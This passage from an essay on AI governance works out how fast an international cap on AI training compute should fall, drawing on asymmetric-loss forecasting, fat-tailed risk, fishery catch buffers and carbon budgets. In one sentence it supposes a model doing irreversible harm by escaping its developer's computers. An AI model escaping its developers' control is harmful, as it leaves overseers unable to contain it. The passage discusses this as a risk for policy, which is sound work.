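Now suppose that a year of research will reveal whether the loose cap is safe. The planner can start strict and loosen the cap in the second year if it proves safe, which has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Starting strict is now better. Starting loose does not benefit from the research in the same way, because a dangerous model may already exist when the results arrive. The prospect of learning lowers the damage at which starting strict becomes the better choice from 20 units to 11.

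The example assumes that research is equally informative under either cap, but a strict cap prevents developers from training the models that would reveal most about the danger. Scher and colleagues partly deal with this by letting inspectors test models from monitored runs and adjust the thresholds. Those tests would show what smaller models can do, but not what models trained above the cap could do.

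It also assumes that the planner can always loosen a strict cap, but the amendment procedure is one of two things that could prevent that. Under MIRI's agreement, the United States and China each have a veto over lasting changes to the thresholds. Either country can therefore keep a fixed cap too loose, or keep an automatically falling cap on its path after everyone else has concluded that it is too strict.

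The more serious problem is collapse. Governments may take years to reach an agreement like this, if they manage it at all, and a failed one would leave them more suspicious of each other. Suppose the strict cap has a probability *q* of driving states out in the first year, the loose cap never does, and after a collapse there is a 50% chance of the same permanent damage. The second year after a collapse is then worth 1 − 0.5 × 15 = −6.5, and the strict start is worth

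0.9 × (1 − q) − 6.5q = 0.9 − 7.4q.

This falls below the loose cap's 0.5 once *q* exceeds about 5%. If the damage is far larger than any benefit, the strict cap is worse only when *q* × 50% exceeds 10%, which means a collapse risk above 20%.

These probabilities are made up to illustrate the dispute. A loose cap causes permanent harm directly, by letting someone build a dangerous model, whereas a strict cap does so only if the agreement breaks down and someone then builds one. That sequence is usually less likely, which supports the advocates' view that a loose cap is worse. But a strict cap loses some of this advantage if it falls so fast that inspectors can't enforce it or governments can't defend it at home. Advocates therefore have a good case for a moderate safety margin but a much weaker one for cutting as fast as possible.

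### Objections to using compute at all

The argument so far has assumed that compute is a reasonable guide to danger. Hooker thinks the relationship is highly uncertain and changes too fast for hard-coded thresholds. If she is right, a cap can lead to both errors at once. Her essay concerns thresholds that trigger reporting and scrutiny, but the objection is stronger against a ban. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues explicitly that compute is too imperfect a proxy to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

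Hooker's evidence is mostly about small models getting better. On a public leaderboard, the average score of the best models with under 13 billion parameters rose from 38.59% to 77.15% in about two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms the older BLOOM, which has 176 billion. This is a serious problem for a fixed threshold that a falling cap is meant to solve. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still treats it as the most widely discussed structural threat to compute governance.

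A falling cap deals less well with her point about inference. She cites estimates that techniques used after pre-training, such as step-by-step reasoning, can improve a model as much as training it with 5 to 20 times the compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) says that developers could use extra inference to make a model below a threshold as powerful as those above it, though the gains level off. For instance, it argues that probably no one could make good use of 100,000 times the usual inference compute on a GPT-4-level model.

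Heim and Koessler suggest a safety buffer of about a factor of ten for such improvements and doubt that the improvements would let a model skip several generations of scaling. Ho estimates that the first reasoning models were worth about a tenfold gain on some benchmarks, which would use up the whole buffer. The starting level of the cap can allow for a one-off gain, but the efficiency rate has to include gains that continue year after year.

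Hooker also shows that nobody has specified precisely what to count. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each input, so a regulator could count the training of all of them or only the active ones. Developers also combine separately trained models or continue training a model that another company released. These gaps matter more under a ban, since developers have more to gain from exploiting them. Better drafting can close some of them. MIRI's definition of a training run, for example, includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but it would still be hard to trace one model's training through several developers.

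Her preferred threshold would adjust automatically to a percentile of the models released each year, alongside an index of several measures of risk. That could work well for choosing which models to examine, but it would not work as a cap. Every lawful model would already be below the previous year's limit, so a cap set at, say, the 95th percentile would fall every year even if methods had not improved.

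Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker raises relevant problems but misunderstands the purpose of thresholds, which is to pick out models for testing. The EU's AI Act works partly this way, since a developer whose model crosses its threshold can try to show that the model poses no systemic risk. Their reply is a good defence of existing laws, but it gives little support to a ban, which leaves no model to test.

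Advocates of a ban therefore need a different reply. MIRI's is that it would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but developers can measure them only after training, when it may be too late to contain the model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes using tests of existing models to calibrate the threshold over time and letting regulators revise it quickly.

MIRI's reply is persuasive if a model could do irreversible harm before anyone finished testing it, for example by escaping from the developer's computers or by speeding up secret research. It is much weaker for dangers that arise only when many people get access to a model. Governments could manage those dangers by letting developers train a model, testing it under tight security and then deciding whether to allow its release. This would sacrifice fewer benefits than banning training.

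## Choosing the rate when one error costs more

Drafters who accept the case for a safety margin can choose its size by stating how much worse it is for the cap to fall too slowly than too fast, then combining that with a probability distribution for the pace of algorithmic progress. Shops solve the same problem when they order stock they can't return.

### The newsvendor problem

A newsvendor buys papers in the morning without knowing how many customers will come. Unsold papers are worthless by evening, and the vendor loses a profit on each customer who finds none left. MIT OpenCourseWare gives a version with Christmas ornaments. A shop buys ornaments for $55 each, sells them for $80, and clears leftovers in January at half price, or $40. The shop loses $15 on each ornament left over and misses $25 of profit on each one it could have sold but didn't stock.

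The shop should keep ordering ornaments until the chance of selling the next one falls below 15/(15 + 25), or 37.5%, because past that point the expected loss outweighs the expected gain. In the example, the chance of selling a seventh ornament is 55% and the chance of selling an eighth is 25%, so the shop should order seven. If a leftover lost only $5, the cut-off would be 5/30, or 17%, and the shop should order eight. The best order depends on the two costs and on the whole distribution of demand, so a single best forecast of demand isn't enough to find it.

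### The percentile rule

For a cap, the uncertain quantity is the true efficiency rate, r, and the order is the decline rate, d, both in orders of magnitude a year. If the cap falls too slowly, the loss is a(r − d). If it falls too fast, the loss is b(d − r). F(d) is the probability that r is below d.

Suppose the planner considers making the decline faster by a tiny amount, ε. With probability 1 − F(d) the cap was falling too slowly, and the change saves aε. With probability F(d) it was already fast enough, and the change costs bε. The change is worthwhile as long as a(1 − F(d)) is larger than bF(d), so the best decline rate is where the two are equal:

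F(d) = a/(a + b).

If lowering the cap too slowly costs nine times as much as lowering it too fast, a/(a + b) is 0.9, and the planner should pick the 90th percentile of the efficiency rate. The length of the schedule doesn't affect this choice as long as r stays constant, because a longer schedule multiplies both costs by the same factor.

Linear costs fit the earlier finding that risk grows with the logarithm of the drift when the dangerous level could lie anywhere in a wide range.

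The ratio between the losses from the two errors is easy to get wrong, though. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) derives the same rule for someone buying protection against an uncertain hazard, who pays for the protection whether or not the hazard arrives. Suppose each order of magnitude of decline in the cap loses 1 unit of benefits, and each order of magnitude of progress that the cap fails to offset does 10 units of harm. A planner who lowers the cap by one order of magnitude too little suffers 10 units of harm but keeps 1 unit of benefits, for a net loss of 9, so the ratio is 9:1, not 10:1. The correction matters most when the harm and the lost benefits are close in size. If the harm is only twice the lost benefits, the ratio is 1:1 and the planner should choose the median.

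The next table applies the rule to the distributions fitted to Ho's 2026 guess for Epoch AI, the view of Scher at MIRI, and two versions of the 2024 language-model study.

| Cost of slow errors to fast errors | Percentile | Ho's 2026 guess | Scher's own view | 2024 study, first version | 2024 study, published and pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 50th | 10× | 20× | 2.7× | 3.0× |
| 3:1 | 75th | 23× | 67× | 3.4× | 6.3× |
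| 9:1 | 90th | 50× | 200× | 4.4× | 19× |
| 19:1 | 95th | 79× | 380× | 5.3× | 47× |
| 99:1 | 99th | 186× | 1,300× | 8.0× | 640× |

Measuring the first version's spread from its whole interval rather than only its fast side gives slightly lower rates, 4.2× at 9:1 and 7.1× at 99:1.

### Evidence matters more than the ratio

A planner who trusts the first version of the 2024 study, and who thinks lowering the cap too slowly is 99 times as bad as lowering it too fast, would divide the cap by 8 each year. A planner who trusts Ho's guess and thinks the two errors are equally bad would divide it by 10. The first planner is more cautious but ends up with the looser cap because of the evidence they chose.

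People who disagree about the ratio also have less at stake than it seems. For a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected loss of a decline rate d = μ + zσ is

σ × [(a + b)φ(z) + z(bΦ(z) − a(1 − Φ(z)))],

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at z and Φ is the probability below z. Suppose Ho's guess is right and the true ratio is 9:1. The 50× decline then has the lowest expected loss. Using the rate for 19:1 raises the loss by 6%, the rate for 3:1 raises it by 23%, and even the rate for 99:1 raises it by only 34%. Ignoring the asymmetry altogether and using the median costs much more, about 2.3 times the minimum.

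Choosing the wrong distribution is worse still. If Ho's guess is right but the planner lowers the cap by 4.4× a year, the 90th percentile of the 2024 study's first version, the expected loss is 4.2 times the minimum. If the narrow 2024 distribution is right but the planner lowers the cap by 50× a year, the expected loss is 4.1 times the minimum. Although the ratios are similar, lowering the cap too slowly does more harm in absolute terms. With b set to 1 unit, it adds 3.1 units to the minimum expected loss, more than three times the 0.9 units added by lowering the cap too fast.

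The cost ratio matters a lot to a planner who is very uncertain. With the pooled 2024 distribution, increasing the ratio from 3:1 to 19:1 raises the decline rate from 6.3× to 47×. Ho's own range is also tentative, and he writes that it might change "depending on the day and what I had for breakfast that morning". Better measurements could settle a dispute about the evidence, but no experiment will reveal how bad it is for the cap to fall too slowly compared with too fast.

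### Costs that are not linear

The best estimate depends on how its user will be penalised for errors. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) illustrates the problem of leaving that penalty unspecified by simulating a volatile asset over 100,000 days. A statistician who knew how the data arose predicted the true average each day, while a pessimist always predicted 0.05. The pessimist had the smaller average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, because forecasting the median minimises expected absolute error, and this asset's median was less than half its mean. The statistician had a much smaller average squared error, which forecasting the mean minimises in expectation.

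Neither Ho nor Scher said which kind of best estimate they were giving. The choice hardly matters on the logarithmic scale, where their ranges are symmetrical and the mean equals the median. But if a planner measured squared error in yearly factors instead of their logarithms, the best single rate under Ho's guess would be 22× rather than 10×, because the small chance of a very high factor raises the mean.

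Percentiles avoid this problem. Gneiting gives the general form of the losses that lead to a percentile. These losses can be linear in orders of magnitude, in yearly factors, or on any other scale that rises with the rate, as long as both kinds of error use the same scale and the ratio of their losses per unit is fixed. The 90th percentile is 50× a year on all of these scales.

If the harm from an error grows with the square of its size, and a cap that falls too slowly does nine times as much harm as one that falls too fast by the same amount, the best rate under Ho's guess is about 30×. Squaring gives little weight to small errors and a lot to large ones in both directions, so this rate is closer to the centre of the guess than the 50× that is best when harm is proportional to the size of the error.

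The economist Hal Varian introduced a smoother asymmetric loss in 1975, in a paper on valuing property. It is known as LINEX because it is roughly linear on one side and exponential on the other. For a cap that falls too slowly when r is larger than d, the loss is proportional to

e^(λ(r − d)) − λ(r − d) − 1,

where λ sets how steep the exponential side is. Zellner (1986), in *Biased Predictors, Rationality and the Evaluation of Forecasts*, gives the best choice, which in this notation is

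d = (1/λ) × ln E[e^(λr)].

E means the expected value. For a bell curve this simplifies to the mean plus λ times half the variance, μ + λσ²/2.

| λ | Cost of a slow error of one order of magnitude a year, relative to a fast one | Decline rate under Ho's guess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 times | 14× |
| 2.3 | 4.8 times | 22× |
| 4 | 16 times | 39× |
| 6.9 | 168 times | 107× |

The rates of 22× and 107× hold expected effective compute constant over one year and three years, respectively. Choosing a rate to meet that target is equivalent to minimizing a LINEX loss with λ equal to 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) times the length of the schedule in years. A planner who adopts the target for three years implicitly judges a slow error of this size to be 168 times as bad as a fast one, a ratio few people would choose if asked.

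If better studies halved σ, the safety margin would shrink to half its size under the percentile rule and to a quarter under LINEX. *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* shows more generally that the right amount of bias in a forecast changes over time as the uncertainty changes.

Zellner's main point was that such a bias is rational. Economic forecasters of his day mostly predicted too little inflation, and he argued that nobody could tell from the errors alone whether they were mistaken or were deliberately avoiding the worse error. Similarly, if a cap fell 50× a year, critics could not tell whether its drafters had overestimated algorithmic progress or added a margin, unless the treaty recorded the estimate and the margin separately.

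### A sudden threshold

The loss from lowering the cap too slowly might instead be a step, with no harm until permitted effective compute reaches the dangerous level and a fixed harm, K, however far it goes beyond. Suppose the cap runs for one year and the dangerous level is known to be ten times the starting cap. The best rate, d, is then the one at which K times the probability density of r at d + 1 equals b × F(d). If K is 20 times the loss from falling one order of magnitude a year too fast, the best rate under Ho's guess is 22× a year, which leaves a 0.7% chance of reaching the dangerous level. If K is 100 times that loss, the best rate is 42× a year, only about double, although the harm is five times as large.

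With a step loss, the best choice can also be not to lower the cap at all. If methods were certain to improve 1,000× a year and inspectors could enforce a decline of at most 50× a year, effective compute would still grow 20-fold a year and pass the dangerous level. Lowering the cap would then sacrifice benefits without preventing this. With a linear loss, a partial decline would still have some value.

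The step describes the harm well if one particular capability level is dangerous, but planners don't know where that level is. If they treat every level in a wide range as equally likely, the expected harm rises in a straight line across that range, and the percentile rule applies again.

### When the tail points towards a ban

All these rules assume that the planner can put sensible probabilities on very fast progress. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that nobody can do this for some catastrophes. He defines a probability distribution as fat-tailed if E[e^(λr)] is infinite, which happens when extreme values become rarer too slowly. A bell curve with a known standard deviation has a thin tail. But researchers have to estimate the standard deviation from a limited number of observations, and allowing for that uncertainty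 turns the bell curve into a Student's t distribution, which has a fat tail. Only about four studies of algorithmic progress are even partly independent, and with four observations the usual calculation gives a t distribution with three degrees of freedom.

Weitzman's example was how much the climate warms when carbon dioxide doubles. He pooled 22 studies and estimated about a 5% chance of warming above 7°C and about a 1% chance above 10°C. The expected harm is infinite because the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than their harm rises. He called this result the dismal theorem and described it as a strong form of a "generalized precautionary principle".

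The theorem applies almost exactly to a cap chosen under LINEX loss. Zellner's formula for the best decline rate contains the same expected value that is infinite under Weitzman's definition of a fat tail. With such a tail, the best rate is also infinite, so the cap should fall to zero at once, banning all training.

If the planner rules out rates above some limit, because nothing improves infinitely fast, the infinity disappears but the result for a compute cap depends heavily on the limit. Weitzman found the same when he answered a similar objection by capping the harm, using an estimate of what society would pay to avoid a catastrophe. For the fat tail, the next table uses the earlier Student's t version of Ho's guess (three degrees of freedom, a centre of 1 order of magnitude a year and a scale of 0.427). The exponential columns use λ = 2.3, and the figures come from numerical integration.

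| Fastest rate considered possible (a year) | Bell curve, exponential cost | Fat tail, exponential cost | Fat tail, linear cost at 9:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200× | 19× | 18× | 40× |
| 1,000× | 22× | 25× | 46× |
| 10,000× | 22× | 44× | 49× |
| 100,000× | 22× | 97× | 49× |
| No limit | 22× | a ban | 50× |

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, recommended a test of this kind. In his example, officials deciding how far to build from an earthquake fault plan for the worst earthquake in 100 years, then in 1,000, then in 10,000, and check whether the safe distance levels off. If it keeps growing, he calls the problem one of strong tail dominance, and no best policy exists. By that test, there is no best decline rate when losses are exponential and the tail is fat, but there is one when losses are linear.

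Nordhaus argued that the dismal theorem needs both a fat tail and harm that grows without limit. The second assumption implies that society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the probability of impact is one in 10 followed by a million zeros, which nobody believes. He examined evidence on past climates and economic collapses and concluded that "no loaded gun of strong tail dominance has been uncovered to date".

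For the decline rate, Nordhaus has the better argument. Effective compute can grow exponentially, but the harm from it can't exceed the loss of everything people value. Harm that rises linearly to some maximum is therefore more believable than harm that rises exponentially and never levels off.

His most useful point is that a policy decision should ignore outcomes the policy can't change. Asteroids that no defence could stop, for example, should not affect a decision about asteroid defence. Similarly, no schedule that inspectors could enforce would keep up with a year in which methods improved 10,000-fold, since even a 50× decline in the cap becomes very hard to police within months. Such cases are reasons to consider other measures, such as restricting research or chips, but they shouldn't be used to set the decline rate.

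We still need to judge how likely extreme rates are, and some of the evidence for them is useless. Ho notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. If efficiency improved fivefold every month, it would improve by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year. The gap between the two models reflects their developers' choices more than the pace of the field.

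Ho estimates in a footnote that if AI systems automated AI research, there would be "something like" a 15% chance of efficiency improving 100,000× in a year. A planner who thought there was a 10% chance of such automation during the schedule would have to add a 1.5% chance of progress at that rate. If the rest of the curve kept its shape, the rate for a 9:1 ratio would rise only from 50× to 55×, and the rate for 19:1 from 79× to 97×. The rate for 99:1 would jump from 186× to 100,000×, which amounts to a ban. A cap that works should make automation less likely, but models trained before it takes effect might still help with research.

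The percentile rule is therefore reliable only at moderate cost ratios. Someone who believes the ratio is 99:1 is in effect arguing for a ban on training, and their case depends on events with a probability of around 1%, which no study has estimated well.

### Rules that ignore probabilities

Planners who don't trust any probability distribution over the pace of algorithmic progress can try one of two rules that need only a range of possible paces. A minimax rule picks the decline rate whose worst possible outcome is least bad. A minimax-regret rule picks the decline rate with the smallest worst-case shortfall from what the planner could have achieved had they known the true pace of progress.

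With Ho's range of 2× to 50× a year and costs of the kind that apply to buying protection, the worst case under any schedule is progress at 50×. If each order of magnitude of protection prevents more harm than it costs, the planner should provide enough to match that rate. Minimax therefore gives a cap that falls 50× a year at every cost ratio in the table, even 1:1.

Regret behaves differently because being too strict also counts. Let L and U be the logarithms of the slowest and fastest possible rates. The largest regret from falling too slowly is a(U − d), and from falling too fast b(d − L). They are equal when

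d = (aU + bL)/(a + b).

| Cost ratio | Percentile rule | Minimax | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 10× | 50× | 10× |
| 3:1 | 23× | 50× | 22× |
| 9:1 | 50× | 50× | 36× |
| 19:1 | 79× | 50× | 43× |
| 99:1 | 186× | 50× | 48× |

At ratios up to 3:1, minimax regret and the percentile rule give almost the same result. At high ratios the percentile rule is much stricter, because it includes rates above 50×, which the other two rules exclude as impossible.

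The rates these rules give depend almost entirely on the top of the range. With Scher's range of 2× to 200×, minimax gives 200× a year and minimax regret at 9:1 gives 126×. Someone has to decide where the range ends, and the only sensible way to do that is to leave out rates that seem too unlikely, so the rules still rely on judgments of probability, even if nobody states them. Minimax regret is still a useful check at moderate ratios. If it gives a similar rate to the percentile rule, the planner knows that the answer doesn't depend much on the shape of the distribution.

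### What a preferred rate implies about costs

The cost ratio is a value judgement, and the people negotiating the cap will reasonably disagree about it. A government that expects AI to cure diseases, or that thinks dangerous models are far off, will see more harm in a strict cap. People who give great weight to future generations will worry more about a catastrophe that would prevent those generations from existing.

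Negotiators could ask each government for its ratio. *Real Estate Price Prediction* did something similar on a small scale, questioning an estate agent to work out how much worse one kind of pricing error was than the other under linear, quadratic and LINEX loss functions. But governments would have an incentive to exaggerate, and most officials have never thought in these terms.

It is easier to infer the cost ratio from a preferred rate. If someone favors a decline rate d and accepts linear costs and a distribution F for the pace of algorithmic progress, their choice implies that the unit costs of lowering the cap too slowly and too fast are in the ratio F(d) to 1 − F(d).

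| Preferred decline rate | Implied ratio under Ho's guess | Under Scher's own view | Under the 2024 study, first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8× (eight-month halving) | 1:5.4 | 1:6.2 | 1.3:1 |
| 10× | 1:1 | 1:1.9 | about 250:1 |
| 22× | 2.8:1 | 1.1:1 | over 5,000:1 |
| 50× | 9:1 | 2.3:1 | over 100,000:1 |

Someone who accepts Ho's guess and still backs the eight-month schedule must believe that falling too fast is more than five times as bad as falling too slowly. Most advocates of a cap say the opposite, so anyone who backs that schedule is more likely relying on the 2024 study, under which it implies a ratio close to 1:1. Someone who trusts the first version of that study and wants a 10× decline must believe that falling too slowly is about 250 times as bad as falling too fast. A ratio that large suggests that the person doesn't really believe that version's narrow interval.

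Preferring the median means treating a cap that is too loose and one that is too strict as equally bad per order of magnitude. This is hard to justify, though still possible, for an advocate who thinks a dangerous model would do permanent damage far larger than any benefit of AI, because a cap that is too strict can also lead to that damage if governments leave the agreement.

Suppose, as in the earlier illustrations, that each order of magnitude of drift adds a 25% chance of the damage, and that if the agreement collapses, the damage follows half the time. Let q be the extra chance that the agreement collapses within a year for each order of magnitude per year by which the cap falls too fast. If the damage is so large that lost benefits hardly count, the cost ratio is 0.25/(0.5q), or 0.5/q.

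The size of the damage cancels out, so a worse catastrophe would not raise the ratio. A ratio of 9:1 requires q, the chance that a cap falling ten times too fast would break up the agreement within a year, to be no more than about 5.6%. A ratio of 99:1 requires q to be about 0.5% or less. An advocate of the median rate has to think q is about 50%.

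## Dividing the safety margin between starting level and decline rate

A planner can make a cap stricter by starting it lower or by making it fall faster. The percentile rule sets only the decline rate, because it penalizes each order of magnitude of drift without accounting for how far the cap starts below the dangerous level. A limit on the probability of ever permitting a dangerous model accounts for both the starting level and the decline rate.

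### A limit on the probability of crossing

Let m be the headroom in orders of magnitude, so that m = 1 means the cap starts at a tenth of the dangerous level. After T years the drift is (r − d)T orders of magnitude, where r is the efficiency rate and d the decline rate. The cap permits a dangerous model once the drift exceeds the headroom, which happens if r is greater than d + m/T. If the planner tolerates a probability e of this happening, then d + m/T must be at least the (1 − e) percentile of r. Calling that percentile Q gives

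d ≥ Q − m/T.

Under Ho's guess for Epoch AI, the 95th percentile for algorithmic progress is 1.90 orders of magnitude (79×) a year, so a planner who tolerates a 5% risk and has no headroom must lower the cap at that rate. Tenfold headroom reduces the required rate to 1.90 − 0.5 = 1.40 orders of magnitude (25×) a year if it is spread over two years, but only to 1.70 (50×) if it is spread over five.

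| Headroom | One-year schedule | Two years | Three years | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79× | 79× | 79× | 79× |
| 10-fold | 7.9× | 25× | 37× | 50× |
| 100-fold | no decline needed | 7.9× | 17× | 31× |
| 500-fold | no decline needed | 3.5× | 9.9× | 23× |

Headroom is a one-off allowance, so it is worth less per year the longer the schedule runs.

Under this rule, the total margin is (Q − μ)T orders of magnitude, where μ is the central estimate of the pace. The planner can use it to start the cap further below the dangerous level, lower the cap faster, or both. Under Ho's guess, the margin is about 0.9 orders of magnitude for each year of the schedule. A two-year schedule that started 62-fold below the dangerous level could therefore fall at the central estimate of 10× a year.

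The required decline rate still depends more on the evidence used for algorithmic progress than on the tolerated risk. With tenfold headroom over two years, the cap must fall 25× a year at a tolerated risk of 5%, 16× at 10%, and 59× at 1%. But at 5%, the required rate is 120× a year under Scher's view for MIRI and only 1.7× under the first version of the 2024 language-model study.

### How long a fixed cap lasts

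A cap that never falls (d = 0) has a lifetime of m/r years. Suppose, for illustration, that danger began at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP with today's algorithms. Nobody has established such a figure. This one is a little above the 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP that at least three models in the 2025 benchmark dataset had exceeded. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would then have 500-fold headroom, or 2.7 orders of magnitude.

| Efficiency rate (a year) | Lifetime of a 10²⁴ cap (years) | Lifetime of a 10²³ cap (years) | Lifetime of a 10²⁴ cap that takes effect in two years (years) |
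|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 5.7 | 7.8 | 3.7 |
| 10× | 2.7 | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| 50× | 1.6 | 2.2 | none |

The last column allows for the delay MIRI expects before an agreement takes effect. At 50× a year, a cap that looked safe when negotiators chose it would permit a dangerous model on the cap's first day. Negotiators could avoid this by defining the starting level relative to the date the treaty takes effect and starting the decline at signing.

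Under Ho's guess, a 10²⁴ cap that took effect now would have a 26% chance of failing within two years and a 57% chance within three. The chance of failure would stay within a 5% limit for about 17 months.

The evidence conflicts on whether these lifetimes are too short or too long. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* accounts for less than a 100-fold efficiency gain at small scale between 2012 and 2023, or at most 1.5× a year. At that pace, the cap would last almost 15 years. Ho calculates 2.23× a year from the same experiments at 10²³ FLOP, which gives 7.7 years. But the experiments left out better data and post-training, so a planner shouldn't rely on either figure.

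Newer evidence suggests the opposite. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) describes a METR investigation, published in November, which found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason.

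A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary safety framework, helps translate this into an efficiency rate. If compute and algorithms each improve 3× a year, effective compute grows 9× a year, and doubling the rate of progress raises that to 81×. If compute still grew 3× a year, algorithms would have to improve 27×. A 10²⁴ cap would then last 1.9 years instead of 5.7.

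The conversion assumes that every point on the benchmark scale takes the same proportional increase in effective compute. It also concerns one company, whose researchers had help from unreleased models that developers under a cap might not have. It still suggests that 3× a year is a poor basis for a fixed cap, and perhaps that the centre of Ho's guess should move up, since he made it in early 2026.

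### What a lower start buys

Schedules that meet the same probability limit all end at the same cap, so one that starts an order of magnitude lower can fall by an order of magnitude less over the whole period. The next table shows four two-year schedules that meet a 5% limit under Ho's guess if the dangerous level is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The last column gives the time until a dangerous model becomes legal if methods improve 186× a year, the 99th percentile.

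| Starting cap (FLOP) | Headroom | Decline rate (a year) | Cap after one year (FLOP) | Cap after two years (FLOP) | Time until crossing at 186× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ | none | 79× | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 8 × 10²² | at once |
| 5 × 10²⁵ | 10-fold | 25× | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 8 × 10²² | 14 months |
| 8 × 10²⁴ | 62-fold | 10× | 8.0 × 10²³ | 8 × 10²² | 17 months |
| 10²⁴ | 500-fold | 3.5× | 2.8 × 10²³ | 8 × 10²² | 19 months |

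The schedule in the top row permits larger runs than the others until the last day, with the same total probability of crossing. But if it fails, it fails immediately, before anyone could measure the pace of algorithmic progress and respond. Headroom gives officials more than a year to notice, which is useful if they review the schedule in that time.

The 5% figure also assumes a steady pace. A breakthrough worth as much as the transformer (9.6×) would push the top schedule past the dangerous level if it arrived in the first few months, whereas tenfold headroom would barely absorb it. The decline rate can offset such a jump only over the following months, and by then someone may already have trained a dangerous model.

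A low starting cap bars developers from larger runs from the first day, even if methods turn out to improve slowly. The starting caps in the second and fourth rows differ by a factor of 50, but the lower one gives only five months more warning. If the planner knows the dangerous level, extra headroom beyond the first tenfold or so adds little time.

### When nobody knows the dangerous level

How uncertain planners are about the capability level to stay below depends on what they are trying to prevent. MIRI distinguishes two aims. Someone worried about job losses might want no model ever to surpass those that existed before the agreement. The level is then that of the strongest existing model, whose training compute regulators could find out. MIRI's own aim is to prevent superintelligence, and nobody knows the level for that, though MIRI hopes it is above today's best models.

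Suppose the headroom follows a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, with a central value of m and a standard deviation of s orders of magnitude, and is independent of the pace of progress. If the planner again tolerates a 5% risk, the decline rate has to satisfy

d ≥ μ − m/T + 1.645 × √(σ² + s²/T²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the pace. When s is zero this reduces to the earlier formula. The next table starts the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP, puts the central estimate of the dangerous level at 5 × 10²⁶ and sets s to 1, so that the true level has about a two-thirds chance of lying within a factor of ten of the estimate.

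| Schedule length | Decline rate if the level is exactly 5 × 10²⁶ | Decline rate if the level is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | no decline needed | 1.5× |
| 2 years | 3.5× | 7.4× |
| 3 years | 9.9× | 14× |
| 5 years | 23× | 26× |

Uncertainty about the level doubles the required decline rate over two years but hardly changes it over five, because an error in the level happens only once, while an error in the pace repeats every year and eventually outweighs it.

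The formula fails when the cap starts too high. With tenfold headroom and s = 1, there is a 16% chance that the starting cap is already above the true dangerous level. No decline rate can then bring the risk below 5%, because a developer could train the dangerous model before the cap had fallen at all. To keep the first-day risk to 5%, the cap has to start at least 1.645 orders of magnitude, or about 44-fold, below the central estimate. In the earlier illustration, where the level was equally likely to lie anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁸ FLOP, starting at 10²⁵ would give a 25% first-day risk.

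It therefore makes sense to choose the starting level first, based on the uncertainty about where danger begins and the size of a plausible breakthrough, and then to calculate the decline rate from the uncertainty about the pace of algorithmic progress. Although a low start protects a long schedule only for its first few years, a fast decline is a poor substitute for one.

### Buffers for fish and carbon

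American fishery managers use almost the same formula. Scientists estimate an overfishing limit, the largest catch that a stock can sustain, and the legal catch limit goes below it:

catch limit = overfishing limit × exp(σ × z).

Here σ measures the scientists' uncertainty about the overfishing limit on a natural-log scale, and z is the normal quantile of P*, the accepted probability that the catch limit exceeds the true overfishing limit. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Harvest Specifications Impact Analysis for 2027-28 Biennium* (2026) puts the maximum P* at 45%. At a P* of 50%, z would be zero, so there would be no buffer.

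At a P* of 45%, z is −0.126. For northern lingcod, the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Preferred 2021 and 2022 Harvest Specifications* (2020) gives a buffer of 7.4%, which reduces an overfishing limit of 5,816 tonnes to a catch limit of 5,386 tonnes. Solving the formula for σ gives about 0.61. For cowcod, a rockfish, the council chose a P* of 40%. The buffers are 23.8% in the better-studied area and 39.8% in the other, which imply σ values of about 1.07 and 2.0.

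On the same scale, Ho's guess has a σ of 1.26 for one year of algorithmic progress and 2.5 for two. After two years, the gain in efficiency is more uncertain than the sustainable catch of the less-studied cowcod stock. The σ values for fisheries also grow with time. National Marine Fisheries Service's *NMFS Report 1* (2019) explains that the council's scientists raised their σ values and now increase them annually as an assessment ages, because its projections become less reliable. This widened the buffers most for poorly understood and rarely assessed stocks.

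The accepted risks are much higher than 5%. For some stocks without a standard estimate of sustainable yield, the Gulf of Mexico Fishery Management Council's *Inventory of ABC Control Rule Tier Systems* (2019) lists options of 50%, 40% and 30%, with 30% as the default. Managers can accept these risks because one year of slight overfishing rarely ruins a stock, and the next assessment can correct the limit. They also estimate the limit from data on actual fish, whereas nobody has observed a model crossing the level that a cap is meant to protect. A treaty shouldn't use these percentages, but it could adopt the same division of labour, in which a scientific committee sets σ and a political council chooses the risk.

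Carbon budgets raise the same choice. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, calculated that the world could emit 500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the start of 2020 for a 50% chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C, 400 billion for a 67% chance and 300 billion for an 83% chance. The IPCC left governments to choose among these probabilities.

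| Accepted chance of crossing | Where it appears | Decline rate with no headroom | With tenfold headroom over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | IPCC's largest of the three budgets | 10× | 3.2× |
| 45% | Pacific fisheries, maximum | 12× | 3.7× |
| 33% | IPCC's middle budget | 17× | 5.5× |
| 30% | Gulf fisheries, default | 19× | 6.1× |
| 17% | IPCC's smallest of the three budgets | 33× | 10× |
| 5% | The illustrations above | 79× | 25× |

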